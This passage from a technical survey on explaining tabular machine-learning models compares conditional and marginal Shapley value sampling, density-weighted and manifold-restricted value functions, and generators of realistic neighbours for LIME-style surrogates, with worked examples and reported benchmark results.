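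The number of close matches falls quickly as the program keeps more features. An exact match has a weight of 1. With 2,000 training rows from a joint normal distribution, a $\sigma$ of 0.1 and an explained row at the mean, the weights add up to about 200 when the program keeps one feature, 10 when it keeps three and 1 when it keeps five. Aas and colleagues therefore also tried combining methods, using nearby rows for sets of up to three kept features and one of the two normal-based samplers for larger sets.

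### Simulations with known distributions

To measure errors, Aas and colleagues generated data from formulas that gave them the true conditional distributions. Each test had ten batches. In each, they trained a model on 2,000 new rows and explained 100 predictions. The error is the average absolute difference between a method's Shapley values and the exact conditional ones.

The tests with three features combined two outcomes, a linear sum and a sum of step functions, with three types of feature distribution. In the linear test with normal features, KernelSHAP did well when the features were independent, but it was less accurate than all the other methods once the correlation exceeded 0.05. The difference was small at that correlation. Calculating the KernelSHAP values and the true values from their formulas gives an average error of about 0.05 per feature, when the true values have an average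 size of about 0.8. At a correlation of 0.5, the error is about 0.3 and the average size about 1.

No sampler was best in every test. The Gaussian sampler was best for normally distributed features, and using nearby rows was best when the data formed two separate clusters. The table shows the hardest case, with ten skewed, heavy-tailed features and a boosted tree model.

| Source of the replaced values | Mean absolute error |
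|---|---|
| Background rows (KernelSHAP) | 1.182 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Nearby rows | 0.307 |
| Nearby rows for up to three kept features, copula for more | 0.236 |
| Nearby rows for up to three kept features, Gaussian for more | 0.199 |

The best combination has about a sixth of KernelSHAP's error. TreeSHAP, a SHAP method for tree models that is supposed to allow for some dependence between features, scored 1.181, no better than KernelSHAP. With ten features, the program could use every possible set of them, so none of these errors come from sampling the sets.

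On real data the exact values are unknown. Aas and colleagues explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 summaries of customers' bank transactions. KernelSHAP and the best combination gave similar values for features that were almost independent of the rest, but very different values for features strongly linked to many others. Aas and colleagues also sorted related features into 12 groups and added up the values in each. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under the combination lowered it most under KernelSHAP.

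### Vine copulas

In *Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas*, Aas, Nagler and colleagues (2021) replaced the single correlation matrix with a vine copula, which builds a joint distribution from two-column pieces (45 of them for ten columns). Each piece can have its own shape, so one pair of columns can be closely linked at low values while another is linked evenly across its whole range.

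They tested this on ten skewed features and a random forest. With 10,000 training rows, the best general-purpose vine method had about 20% of the error of the best earlier method when dependence was strong, and about 50% when it was weaker. With only 100 training rows, the advantage mostly disappeared because a vine has too many parts to estimate from so little data. The faster vine method took about ten times as long as the Gaussian copula, and the slower one took up to 100 times as long.

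The extra shapes help with the abalone measurements, where all the correlations between the features are above 0.775 and small animals are small in every respect. When Aas, Nagler and colleagues fixed the shell weight at a low value of 0.1 and drew the length, the Gaussian copula and independent draws both produced animals far outside the range of the real ones, while the vine's draws stayed within it. But the study left out the animals' sex, the only categorical column, because many of the methods become more complicated with discrete data.

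### Samplers for categories

Categorical columns make $v(S)$ easier to estimate, because a program can average the model's predictions over the real rows that share all the kept labels. This method uses no synthetic rows, and it works well if the table has few columns and many rows.

Sampling only from rows that match the kept values exactly fails when those values are unique. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider a row whose value in every column occurs nowhere else in the data. Whichever feature the program keeps first, the only match is the row itself, so that feature gets the whole difference between the row's prediction and the average prediction. Averaging over all orders gives every feature the same share. If the prediction is 0.9, the average is 0.5 and there are ten features, each gets 0.04, regardless of how the model uses them.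 Accepting near matches avoids this, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the attributions changed with the definition of "near".

For the nearby-rows sampler, Aas and colleagues suggest one-hot encoding or a distance that handles both labels and numbers. Labels are harder to handle with the normal-based samplers, and they think the most promising approach is to learn a numeric code for each label first.

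In later work from the same research group, Redelmeier, Jullum and Aas (2020) handle mixed tables directly with conditional inference trees, which split the data only where a statistical test finds a link between columns. For each set of kept columns, the program grows a tree that predicts the replaced columns from the kept ones. It then finds the leaf that the explained row falls into and draws replacements from the training rows in that leaf. If a tree splits on pregnancy, for example, the replacements for a pregnant person can come only from women.

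Fitting a separate tree for each of 1,022 sets is still a lot of work. Frye and colleagues instead train one neural network, a variational autoencoder, to fill in any missing columns from the others. Olsen and colleagues (2022) developed this approach for tables with both labels and numbers. Frye and colleagues also offer a way to skip the sampling, which is to train a model $g$ to predict the black box's output from real rows with some values blanked out. The squared error $(f(x)-g(x_S))^2$ is smallest on average when $g(x_S)$ equals the conditional $v(S)$.

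Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that both have weaknesses. The autoencoder can change the values of features that were meant to stay fixed. The second model has a harder task than the black box because it must handle every pattern of blanks. If it is flexible enough to fit its training data perfectly, it reproduces the exact-match averages, including the equal shares for rows with unique values.

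### A model that reads one column

Better estimates don't settle whether the conditional distribution is the right one to estimate. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. In the row being explained, both features are 1, so the prediction is 1. The average prediction is 0.

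| Features kept | Average prediction, marginal sampling | Average prediction, conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The samplers differ only when the program keeps only $x_2$. Marginal sampling then draws $x_1$ from its full distribution, which has a mean of 0. Conditional sampling draws $x_1$ from values that fit $x_2=1$, which have a mean of 0.9. With marginal sampling, $x_1$ therefore gets all the credit. With conditional sampling, $x_2$ gets $\tfrac12(0.9-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.45$, and $x_1$ gets the remaining 0.55.

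Anyone told only that $x_2$ is 1 would expect a prediction of about 0.9, so $x_2$ carries information about the output, but changing it in the input would not affect the prediction. The pair gets a total of 1 with either sampler, so reporting one value for a group of related features, as in the mortgage study, can remove this kind of disagreement. It won't when the groups are themselves related, as with the customer who got opposite results.

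The conditional values can also look odd. If $x_1$ is 0.4 and $x_2$ is 1, then $x_2$ again gets 0.45 and $x_1$ gets −0.05. The only feature the model reads gets a negative value, although it is above average and raises the prediction. This happens because an $x_2$ of 1 would lead one to expect an $x_1$ higher than 0.4.

At a correlation of 0.9, the unused feature gets the larger absolute value in 36% of rows. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) reports almost the same example with a correlation of 0.85. There, the unused feature got the larger absolute value in more than 30% of 500 rows, close to the 32% that the formula gives.

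### The case for marginal sampling

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that KernelSHAP's shortcut is correct and that attempts to improve it are a mistake. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers that enter the program. Age and income are related in the world, but in the program the inputs cause the output, and anyone can set one input without changing the others.

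In causal notation, $do(X_S=x_S)$ means setting the kept inputs to given values, as opposed to observing that they have those values. Setting them leaves the other inputs with their usual joint distribution, so

$$E[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=E[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})].$$

The right-hand side is the average that KernelSHAP estimates by splicing. The argument is only about the program, so it requires no knowledge of what causes what in the world.

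Janzing and colleagues support this with simulations on linear models and a test on smartphone sensor data, in which they predicted one random column from three others, 1,000 times. Marginal values had much smaller errors than conditional ones. But they defined the correct value of a feature as its slope times its distance from the mean, which is exactly what marginal sampling gives for a linear model. Aas and colleagues count the same answer as an error in their linear tests, because they defined the conditional values as correct. Each set of simulations measures how well a program computes a quantity the researchers had already chosen, so neither can be used to choose between marginal and conditional sampling.

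The causal argument is stronger than the simulations. It establishes what would happen if someone changed the inputs, including to combinations that never occur, but it doesn't show whether a user wants to know about those.

Sundararajan and Najmi object to conditional values because these values credit features the model doesn't use. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements, and it used only three: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood test. Conditional sampling gave non-zero values to the other seven. This could do harm in a fairness review, where a company that had removed a protected characteristic from its model, as required, might see an explanation in which the characteristic still appears to matter.

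### The case for conditional sampling

Frye and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from a fairness example. They trained a neural network on UCI Adult, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The second network made the same prediction as the first for 98.5% of people. The value for sex fell to zero with marginal sampling but stayed about the same with conditional sampling.

The second network could do this because other columns reveal a person's sex, such as the relationship column, which includes the labels "husband" and "wife". Frye and colleagues conclude that marginal values can hide a bias that remains in the model's behaviour. An explanation that depends only on realistic rows can't change if the model's behaviour on those rows stays the same.

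But the same property can hide a discriminatory rule. At the moving company, the model gives a score of 1 only to men who lift well, whereas a neutral model would give 1 to anyone who lifts well. The two models agree on every real applicant because no woman in the data lifts well. For a man who lifts well, the Shapley values are as follows.

| Model | Sex, marginal | Lifting, marginal | Sex, conditional | Lifting, conditional |
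|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requires a man who lifts well | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Requires only lifting | 0 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.47 |

Marginal sampling distinguishes the models, but conditional sampling can't. The 0.03 that conditional sampling assigns to sex comes entirely from men in the data lifting better on average. An auditor looking for indirect discrimination through related columns has a reason to prefer conditional values, while one looking for an explicit rule against women needs marginal values.

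Frye and colleagues also compared the conditional and marginal values with the results of retraining. They trained a random forest to predict whether a person had used LSD from ten yes/no columns of a drug-use survey, such as whether the person had used ecstasy or mushrooms. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of columns and used the forests' accuracy to calculate how much each column adds on average. These figures agreed with the original forest's conditional values, averaged over the data, but not with its marginal values.

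The agreement follows from the mathematics. If a model $f$ gives the true probability of an outcome $y$, its average over realistic rows with the kept values $x_S$ is

$$E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]=p(y\mid x_S).$$

A good model retrained on those columns alone estimates the same probability. The test therefore confirms that conditional values measure how well each column predicts the outcome in the data, which is useful to a researcher who wants to know what is associated with LSD use. It doesn't show that the original forest relied on each column that much, because another accurate model would have nearly the same conditional values even if it relied on different columns.

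Frye and colleagues also object that marginal values depend on extrapolation, as in their test with the outlier detector. The objection matters less in the one-column example, where the model returns $x_1$ everywhere and marginal sampling gives exactly the right answer.

### True to the model or to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional sampling is "application dependent". In their two real examples, they favour marginal values, which are true to the model, for credit risk, and conditional values, which are true to the data, for biological discovery.

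The one-column example fits this view. Suppose $x_1$ is a credit applicant's income, $x_2$ is their savings, and the model's score depends only on income. An applicant who learned that savings contributed 0.45 might save more and find that the score hadn't changed. But when a biologist measures two related proteins, the fitted model may use only one of them, almost by chance, and a value of zero for the other would wrongly suggest that it has nothing to do with the disease.

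A third purpose is to describe what would happen if an applicant's circumstances changed. If the applicant gets a better-paid job, their savings and debts will probably change too, and neither sampler predicts how. Taufiq and colleagues point to a causal variant by Heskes and colleagues (2020) that accounts for how the real features affect one another. It needs a causal diagram of the features, which few users of a credit model have.

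Even when marginal values suit the purpose of an explanation, they can still be manipulated through unrealistic rows. Two groups of researchers have looked for a value function that still works by setting inputs but gives unrealistic rows less influence.

### Weighting by joint density

Yeh and colleagues multiply each prediction by the probability density of the row that produced it. With a single background row $b$, the earnings of a set become

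$$v(S)=f(x_S,b_{\bar S})\,p(x_S,b_{\bar S}).$$

A splice that would never occur in real data has a density near zero, so the model's output there has little effect on the explanation. The program can estimate the density with a classifier trained to tell real rows from splices. If the classifier gives a row the probability $c$ of being real, the row's density is proportional to $c/(1-c)$, provided the training set has equal numbers of both kinds and all the splices are equally likely. This is much easier than estimating a conditional distribution for every kept set. Yeh and colleagues also prove that their value function is the only one that satisfies a set of axioms, one of which limits the effect of changes to the model where the density is low.

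They tested this limit on UCI Adult. They biased the incomes towards one sex, trained a network on the data, then altered the network to reverse the bias on unrealistic rows. The altered network agreed with the original on over 99% of test rows. The importance of sex fell sharply with splicing but hardly changed with density weighting.

The estimated conditional values also fell by more than half, which seems to contradict Frye and colleagues. Part of the reason is that their guarantee holds for exact conditional distributions, and the test had to use estimates. Yeh and colleagues add that conditional values can be vulnerable in sparse regions even without estimation error. If the person whose prediction is being explained has a very rare value, every row that shares it has a low density, but conditional sampling still gives those rows full weight when it holds that value fixed.

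The weakness of density weighting is that it explains $f$ times $p$ instead of $f$. Taufiq and colleagues give an example with two independent standard normal features and the model $f(x)=\exp(x_1^2/2)$. The density is proportional to $\exp(-x_1^2/2-x_2^2/2)$, so the $x_1$ terms cancel in the product and leave $\exp(-x_2^2/2)$. The method therefore gives $x_1$ a value of zero, although it is the only feature the model uses. A model that returned 0.5 for every row would get non-zero values, because the features would receive credit for making a row more or less typical.

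### Discarding unrealistic splices

Taufiq and colleagues' own method, ManifoldShap, uses the density only to decide which rows to keep. The program splices as KernelSHAP does, discards every row outside a region $Z$ of realistic rows, and averages the predictions for the rest:

$$v(S)=\frac{E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\,\mathbf 1\{(x_S,X_{\bar S})\in Z\}\bigr]}{P\bigl((x_S,X_{\bar S})\in Z\bigr)}.$$

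The indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 for rows inside $Z$ and 0 for rows outside it. The user can define $Z$ as all rows above some density, as the smallest region that contains, say, 99.9% of the data, or as all rows that a trained classifier labels as real.

The two household models from the discussion of LIME show the effect. Both give real households the same scores, but the switching model uses spending instead of income when the income and spending bins are far apart. Suppose each income bin and each spending bin contains a quarter of households, and the household being explained is in the top bin for both.

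| Method | Income-only model: income | Income-only model: spending | Switching model: income | Switching model: spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All splices | 0.15 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| Realistic splices only | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Without the unrealistic combinations, the two models get the same explanation, and income comes first in both. But spending gets 0.05 even in a model that never uses it. If the program keeps the top spending bin, only the top two income bins can realistically go with it, so the average prediction rises from 0.25 to 0.35. An unused feature is sure to get zero only if its value doesn't affect which rows count as realistic.

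Taufiq and colleagues measured the same trade-off in their version of the one-column example. They explained the original model and an altered one that added $5x_2$ outside a region containing 99.9% of the data.

| Method | Rows where $x_2$ ranks first, original model | Rows where $x_2$ ranks first, altered model |
|---|---|---|
| All splices | 0% | over 50% |
| Realistic splices only | 4% | about 10% |

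Ideally both columns would contain zeros, since the altered model still returns $x_1$ for nearly all real rows. A larger region brings the results closer to those of ordinary splicing. A smaller one protects better against odd behaviour outside the data, but credits inputs less accurately for how the model itself uses them.

Taufiq and colleagues also ran a harder test on the COMPAS records, with a model that used only race on realistic rows and two irrelevant columns elsewhere. With all splices, an irrelevant column ranked first more often than race did. This also happened with conditional sampling, because they had made the irrelevant columns correlate with race. With realistic splices only, race ranked first for most people and an irrelevant column never did. The test favoured their method, since the rigged model switched behaviour at the edge of the same region the explainer used. A real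 lender's model wouldn't share that boundary, and any tricks inside the explainer's region would still work.

Discarding unrealistic rows can remove nearly all of them when the realistic region is narrow. In the earlier table with five closely linked pairs of columns, some sets of kept features produce a realistic splice only about once in 4,000 attempts, so with 100 background rows the program would usually have no rows left to average.

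## Learning to generate realistic neighbours

Discarding unrealistic rows works only if the sampler produces realistic ones often enough. A generative model instead learns from the training data how the columns vary together, then generates new rows that approximately follow the same joint distribution. The explainer uses the black box to label these rows and fits a surrogate to them, as LIME does.

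Realistic rows would correct the error in the earlier hospital example. When the features were drawn separately, the surrogates for the two trees had pregnancy coefficients of 0.8 and 0.4. Without pregnant men in the sample, both surrogates have a coefficient of 0.8 for pregnancy and zero for sex. They reproduce every prediction exactly, but they no longer show that the trees differ.

### A generator for mixed tables

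*Modeling Tabular Data using Conditional GAN* (Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues, 2019) introduced CTGAN, a model that generates rows for tables with both numeric and categorical columns. CTGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into rows, and the critic scores how real each row looks. The critic learns to separate real rows from generated ones, while the generator learns to make rows that score higher.

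Numeric columns often have several peaks, as 57 of 123 did in the data sets that Xu and colleagues examined. CTGAN therefore fits a mixture of normal curves to each numeric column and codes each value as one of the curves and a position within it. The position of a value $c$ is $(c-\eta)/(4\phi)$, where $\eta$ is the curve's mean and $\phi$ its standard deviation. In the primary school from the LIME discussion, one curve might describe the pupils' ages and another the staff's, with the staff curve having a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 11.5. An age of 50 then becomes "staff curve, 0.11".

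For a categorical column, the generator produces one label from the list. A generator that never produces rare labels loses little in the critic's scores, so CTGAN oversamples them during training. At each step, it picks a categorical column and then a label, with a probability proportional to the logarithm of the label's frequency. A label with 10,000 rows is picked four times as often as one with 10 rows, instead of 1,000 times as often. The generator receives the chosen label as an input and is penalised if its row has a different one. After training, a user can therefore ask for rows with a particular label.

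### Linear model trees on generated rows

*Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees* (Lahiri and Edakunni, 2020) combines CTGAN with a stronger surrogate, a linear model tree, which is a decision tree with a linear or logistic regression in each leaf. Their program, LMTE, uses both to explain individual predictions.

1. It finds the case's nearest neighbours in the training data (20 in the experiments).
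2. It rescales the numeric columns, one-hot encodes the categorical ones and trains a CTGAN on these neighbours.
3. It generates 500 rows, converts them back to the original format and queries the black box.
4. It fits a linear model tree to the rows and their predictions.

The user gets the conditions on the case's path through the tree and the coefficients in the leaf it reaches. For one loan applicant, the conditions were more than 3.5 accounts opened in the past 24 months and a credit utilization of at most 81.4. In the neighbouring leaf, which covers higher utilization, different features had the largest coefficients.

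Twenty rows are very little training data for a GAN. A label that none of the 20 neighbours has can't appear in the generated rows, so if all 20 are men, the surrogate can't learn how sex affects the black box's predictions.

On the German credit, COMPAS and census income data, LMTE's surrogate agreed with a random forest on 95–97% of synthetic rows. The figure was 87–88% for LIME and 99% for LORE, which generates rows with a genetic algorithm. Other tests help separate the effect of the rows from that of the surrogate. The table shows the share of predictions on which the surrogate and the forest agreed.

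| Surrogate | Trained on | Tested on | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Banknotes | Pima diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | LIME's rows | LIME's rows | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Model tree | LIME's rows | LIME's rows | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Model tree | CTGAN's rows | CTGAN's rows | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Linear | LIME's rows | CTGAN's rows | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
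| Model tree | CTGAN's rows | LIME's rows | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Replacing the linear surrogate with a tree gives nearly all of the improvement, even on LIME's own rows. Lahiri and Edakunni note that LIME's surrogate usually does better on CTGAN's rows than their tree does on LIME's, and take this as evidence that CTGAN's rows contain less noise. The wider spread of LIME's rows could also explain the difference. They cover much of the data, including the area near the case, while a tree trained around 20 neighbours has to extrapolate to the rest.

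None of these scores comes from real rows. In another test, the model to be explained was a shallow decision tree, so the features it used for each case were known. LMTE ranked 75%, 82% and 82% of those features in the top half on the breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes data, compared with 72%, 81% and 98% for LIME. The more realistic neighbourhood therefore brought no clear gain.

Training a new GAN for every explanation is also slow. Saito, Capel and colleagues (2020), in *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*, train one CTGAN for the whole table. For each case, they use it to generate rows conditioned on all the case's categorical labels, then discard rows with a low critic score. CTGAN is trained with only one label specified at a time, so this goes beyond what the generator was trained to do. If the generated rows did match all the labels, every categorical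 column would be constant and the surrogate couldn't estimate the effect of any label.

Saito and colleagues compared their method's explanations with LIME's by precision, the measure that Anchors uses. Their method had higher precision than LIME on COMPAS (73.3% versus 71.5%) and German credit (77.9% versus 74.6%), but lower precision on data about crime in US communities (80.6% versus 82.9%).

### CALIME: drawing causes before effects

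A GAN learns relationships without making them explicit. In *Boosting Synthetic Data Generation with Effective Nonlinear Causal Discovery*, Cinquini, Giannotti and Guidotti (2023) point out that the data it generates isn't guaranteed to follow them either. Their generator first looks for a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and then uses the graph to generate rows.

To find an arrow between age and education, for example, the program first tests whether the two columns are related. If they are, it fits a curve that predicts education from age and checks whether the errors are independent of age. It then does the same for a curve that predicts age from education, checking the errors against education. If only the first curve has independent errors, the program infers that age influences education. If both curves pass or both fail, it infers neither direction.

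The original version of this procedure can handle only about seven columns, because it tests every combination. Cinquini and colleagues therefore cut each column into bins, search for bins that often occur together, and test only the columns in those patterns.

Cinquini and Guidotti (2022), in *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, put this generator into LIME and call the result CALIME. In training, CALIME finds the graph, fits a distribution to each column without a cause, and fits a regression that predicts each remaining column from its causes. It then makes a neighbour of the case in four steps.

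1. It picks some of the columns without causes at random.
2. It draws new values for them from their fitted distributions.
3. It uses the regressions to update the columns that depend on them.
4. It leaves all other columns at the case's values.

The method then weights the rows by distance and fits a linear surrogate. If age influences education, the sampler can't give a 24-year-old a doctorate without changing the age. It has to change the age first and then predict education from the new age.

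As published, step 3 uses the regression's prediction without adding random error. If age is the only cause of education, synthetic people of the same age always have the same education level, whereas real people of the same age can differ. CALIME also works only with numeric columns. A change from "nurse" to "welder" has no numeric error to test, so Cinquini and Guidotti would need another method of causal discovery for tables that mix numeric and categorical columns.

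The arrows may be wrong. On the banknote data, the program drew arrows from entropy to variance and from variance to kurtosis. Cinquini and Guidotti say this reflects a physical process. But all three columns are measurements of the same image, so a shared cause is at least as plausible. The method assumes that no hidden shared causes exist. A wrong arrow can still produce plausible rows, because sampling depends more on the relationship between the columns than on its direction.

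Knab and colleagues report that half of the LIME variants they surveyed have no public code, and that many papers compare a new variant only with standard LIME. Cinquini and Guidotti, however, compared LIME with three variants: CALIME, the CTGAN variant by Saito and colleagues, and DLIME, which uses clusters of real rows. The table shows how well each method's linear surrogate fitted its neighbourhood, measured by $R^2$.

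| Data set | LIME | CALIME | CTGAN variant | DLIME (real rows) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 0.657 | 0.661 | 0.643 | 0.608 |
| Red wine | 0.489 | 0.683 | 0.625 | 0.611 |
| Image segments | 0.398 | 0.453 | 0.446 | 0.413 |
| Breast cancer | 0.650 | 0.726 | 0.715 | 0.705 |

CALIME has the best fit on all four, but each method is again scored on its own rows. CALIME's rows vary in fewer independent directions than LIME's, which can make the black box easier to fit.

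CALIME's explanations of similar cases were more alike than LIME's when the explanations used more than four features, but not when they used four or fewer. CALIME took about ten times as long as LIME, which takes less than a second.

### A spiral and two crescents

With artificial data, an explanation can be compared with the known shape of the data, not only with its own sample. In *MeLIME*, Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues (2020) placed 10,000 points along a spiral in two numeric columns and trained a neural network to predict each point's distance along the curve. They then explained the prediction at (0, 8). The spiral runs almost horizontally there, so moving along it changes the first coordinate about eight times as much as the second.

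For a network trained on points along a spiral, LIME gave more importance to the second coordinate. Many of its synthetic rows fell between the spiral's arms, where the network had no training data. To make each synthetic row, MeLIME picked a random training row near the case being explained and added a little normal noise. Its surrogate gave more importance to the first coordinate, with the correct sign. For tables with more columns, MeLIME compresses the columns into fewer dimensions before sampling. In a test on one iris flower, its surrogate differed from a random forest by at most 0.04, compared with about 0.12 for LIME.

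The spiral test is stronger evidence than a fit score because the spiral's formula gives the correct answer for real points. But Botari and colleagues tested only one point, and the formula doesn't cover the gaps, so LIME may have described the network's behaviour there accurately.

Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, gradually varied how realistic the sample was. They trained a random forest on the two-moons data (two noisy interlocking crescents) and chose 50 points to explain. Around each point, they first drew rows uniformly within 0.2 in both columns. They then moved the sample closer to the data distribution with a quantile transform, which adjusts each column's values to match the quantiles of the data. They used from 2 to 100 quantiles, with more quantiles giving a closer match.

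For each setting, they fitted a linear surrogate and compared its coefficients with those of a reference surrogate trained on rows from the true distribution. The coefficients got closer to the reference values as the sample became more like the data.

Kleinlein and colleagues concede that this may seem "somewhat trivial". A surrogate depends on its sample, so making two samples alike makes their surrogates alike. If they had used the uniform surrogate as the reference, the same experiment would have shown realistic sampling moving away from it. The experiment does show that approximate realism is enough to get close to the realistic surrogate, which matters because no generator is perfect. But they never compared either surrogate with how the forest's predictions change when one column changes, so the experiment doesn't establish that the reference describes the forest correctly.

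### What generators get wrong

In *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?*, Kapar, Koenen and Jullum (2025) looked for the mistakes a generator makes. They used TabSyn, a recent diffusion-based generator (it learns to turn noise into data in small steps), to imitate 47,876 rows of the UCI Adult census data. They then trained boosted trees to distinguish real rows from synthetic ones and examined which features revealed that a row was synthetic.

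The feature `education_num` codes the level of education as a whole number, but TabSyn also produced values in between, such as 9.4. The effect on an explanation depends on the black box. A tree treats 9.4 like either 9 or 10, but a neural network can return a prediction that no real person would get. Rounding the generated values to whole numbers removes this error.

Rare occupations were harder to repair. TabSyn produced too few people in protective services. It produced about the right number of people with an unknown occupation, but the detector still recognized them easily, probably because the occupation didn't fit their other values. The most common occupations looked much more realistic. CTGAN's training rule addresses the same problem, but an explainer may still have to use the generator's least realistic rows as neighbours for someone with a rare job.

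A combination of values could be unrealistic even when each value was common enough. One synthetic person was a 17-year-old woman whose schooling ended in seventh or eighth grade. Only 0.7% of real 17-year-olds in the data have that level of education, and the average age of people with it is 49. The detector gave her a 4% chance of being real.

Kapar and colleagues also tested CTGAN on a table of nursery school applications whose nine columns are all categorical. The detector was correct about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. CTGAN generated some labels too often or too rarely, and it didn't fully reproduce the link between a family's health rating and the decision on its application.

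### The price of realistic rows

LIME needs only a short summary of each column, but a generator needs the rows themselves, which someone auditing a vendor's model may not have. It also needs enough rows to learn from. For the breast cancer data, Cinquini and Guidotti set aside 141 rows to find the causal links among 30 columns, which form 435 pairs.

The black box may give nearly all realistic neighbours the same prediction as the case being explained. Suppose a lender's model refuses 1% of the people who resemble a particular successful applicant. Among 500 realistic neighbours there are about five refusals, too few to show which of a dozen features would change the decision. A surrogate that always predicts approval would still have a fidelity of 99%. Samplers that search for the decision boundary find more refusals, but the refused applicants may be impossible people. The problem is smaller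 if the black box returns probabilities, because these can vary even when every neighbour is approved.

Correlated columns cause another difficulty. By keeping the correlations, a realistic sampler gives up the main statistical advantage of separate draws. If two columns have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of each one's coefficient in a linear surrogate is

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times what it would be with uncorrelated columns, other things being equal. The factor is 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9 and 50 at 0.99. In the second case, 500 realistic rows determine the separate coefficients about as precisely as 10 independent ones. The predicted effect of raising both columns together stays stable.

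If one column is an exact linear function of another, more rows don't help a linear model separate their effects. Suppose the black box returns $x_1$ and every row has $x_2=x_1$. Coefficients of 1 and 0 fit perfectly, and so do 0.5 and 0.5. A ridge penalty would split the weight evenly, although the black box doesn't use $x_2$. Step 3 of CALIME can create such columns even if the real ones are only correlated, because it leaves out the random error.

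### Real neighbours and filters

The simplest way to get realistic rows is to use real ones. DLIME does this by replacing random perturbations with clusters of the data, as *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes. It doesn't require training a generator, and in Cinquini and Guidotti's comparison it fitted better than LIME on three of the four data sets. But the correlations remain, and so does the problem with sparse data that Visani and colleagues raised.

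In *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets*, Vascotto, Blasone and colleagues (2025) generate neighbours that are close to real records but don't copy them. They studied a neural network that predicts frost in Poland from eight weather variables. Frost occurs in about 1% of the records. Their program sorts real records into clusters of about ten records each and takes the most central record of each cluster. To make a neighbour, it moves the values of the case being explained about 5% of the way towards one of these central records, chosen at random from a few nearby. It discards neighbours that change the predicted class.

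They used the neighbours to test whether explanations stay similar when the weather changes slightly. The explanations changed more with plain random noise than with these neighbours, and the difference was greatest for frost. The final step suits this test but would harm a surrogate, because it removes the rows that show what separates frost from no frost.

An explainer can keep a simple sampler and filter out the least realistic rows it generates. The local outlier factor compares the density of real data around a row's nearest neighbours with the density around the row itself. A score near 1 means the two densities are similar, and a high score means the row is more isolated than its neighbours. *ACE* (2025), which searches for small changes that reverse a prediction, discards rows with a score above 1.5. An explainer could instead keep such rows and give them less weight.

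Another filter keeps only the generated points inside the convex hull of the training data, which contains every weighted average of real rows. *Dual feature-based and example-based explanation methods* (2024) proposes it to keep generated points closer to the training data. In the earlier example, where two features always lie within 0.1 of each other, the filter would remove every unrealistic row. For the spiral, however, it would keep points in the gaps between the arms. An earlier method by three of MeLIME's authors follows the shape of the data more closely, but it works only with a few columns.

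### Measuring realism

The easiest measure is the average distance from each synthetic row to its nearest real row. On the banknote data, Cinquini and Guidotti report 0.085 for CALIME, 0.188 for LIME and 0.193 for DLIME. DLIME got the worst score even though it uses real rows. A short distance can mean that a sampler draws points where the data are dense, so a user should compare the score with the same measure for held-out real rows near the case.

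Distance can also miss impossible combinations. In a table with 12 columns, a synthetic row for a pregnant man and one for a man with a slightly different job may each differ from a real man's row in just one cell.

A two-sample test checks whether the synthetic and real rows could come from the same distribution. Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, used one to compare LIME's altered texts with real documents close to the one being explained. With samples of 20 or more, the test found a difference for all 717 documents. With enough rows, though, such a test will detect even a trivial difference, and detecting one doesn't show whether the explanation changed.

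A detector like the one Kapar and colleagues used gives more detail, because a user can see which columns and combinations it relies on. It has to be flexible enough to detect combinations. In the earlier table of 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic people, drawing sex and pregnancy separately preserved the numbers of women and of pregnant people. A logistic regression with one coefficient for sex and one for pregnancy therefore couldn't distinguish the real people from the synthetic ones, and the synthetic data would get a perfect score.

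Even the best possible detector would be right only 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing, because few people in either version are pregnant. But half of the synthetic pregnant people are men, and these men halve the pregnancy coefficient for the second tree. An average realism score can therefore be good even when many of the rows that determine one feature's coefficient are unrealistic.

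A detector's results also depend on which real data the neighbours are compared with. Neighbours of a 70-year-old are mostly old, so a detector trained to tell them from the whole data set could recognize them by their age, even if they are realistic. Comparing them with real people of about 70 is fairer, but the data set may contain few such people.

A user can also test the surrogate directly, as with an anchor, by comparing its predictions with the black box's on held-out real rows near the case. This catches a surrogate that fits only the synthetic rows it was trained on. But when columns are strongly correlated, surrogates with very different coefficients can all pass this test.
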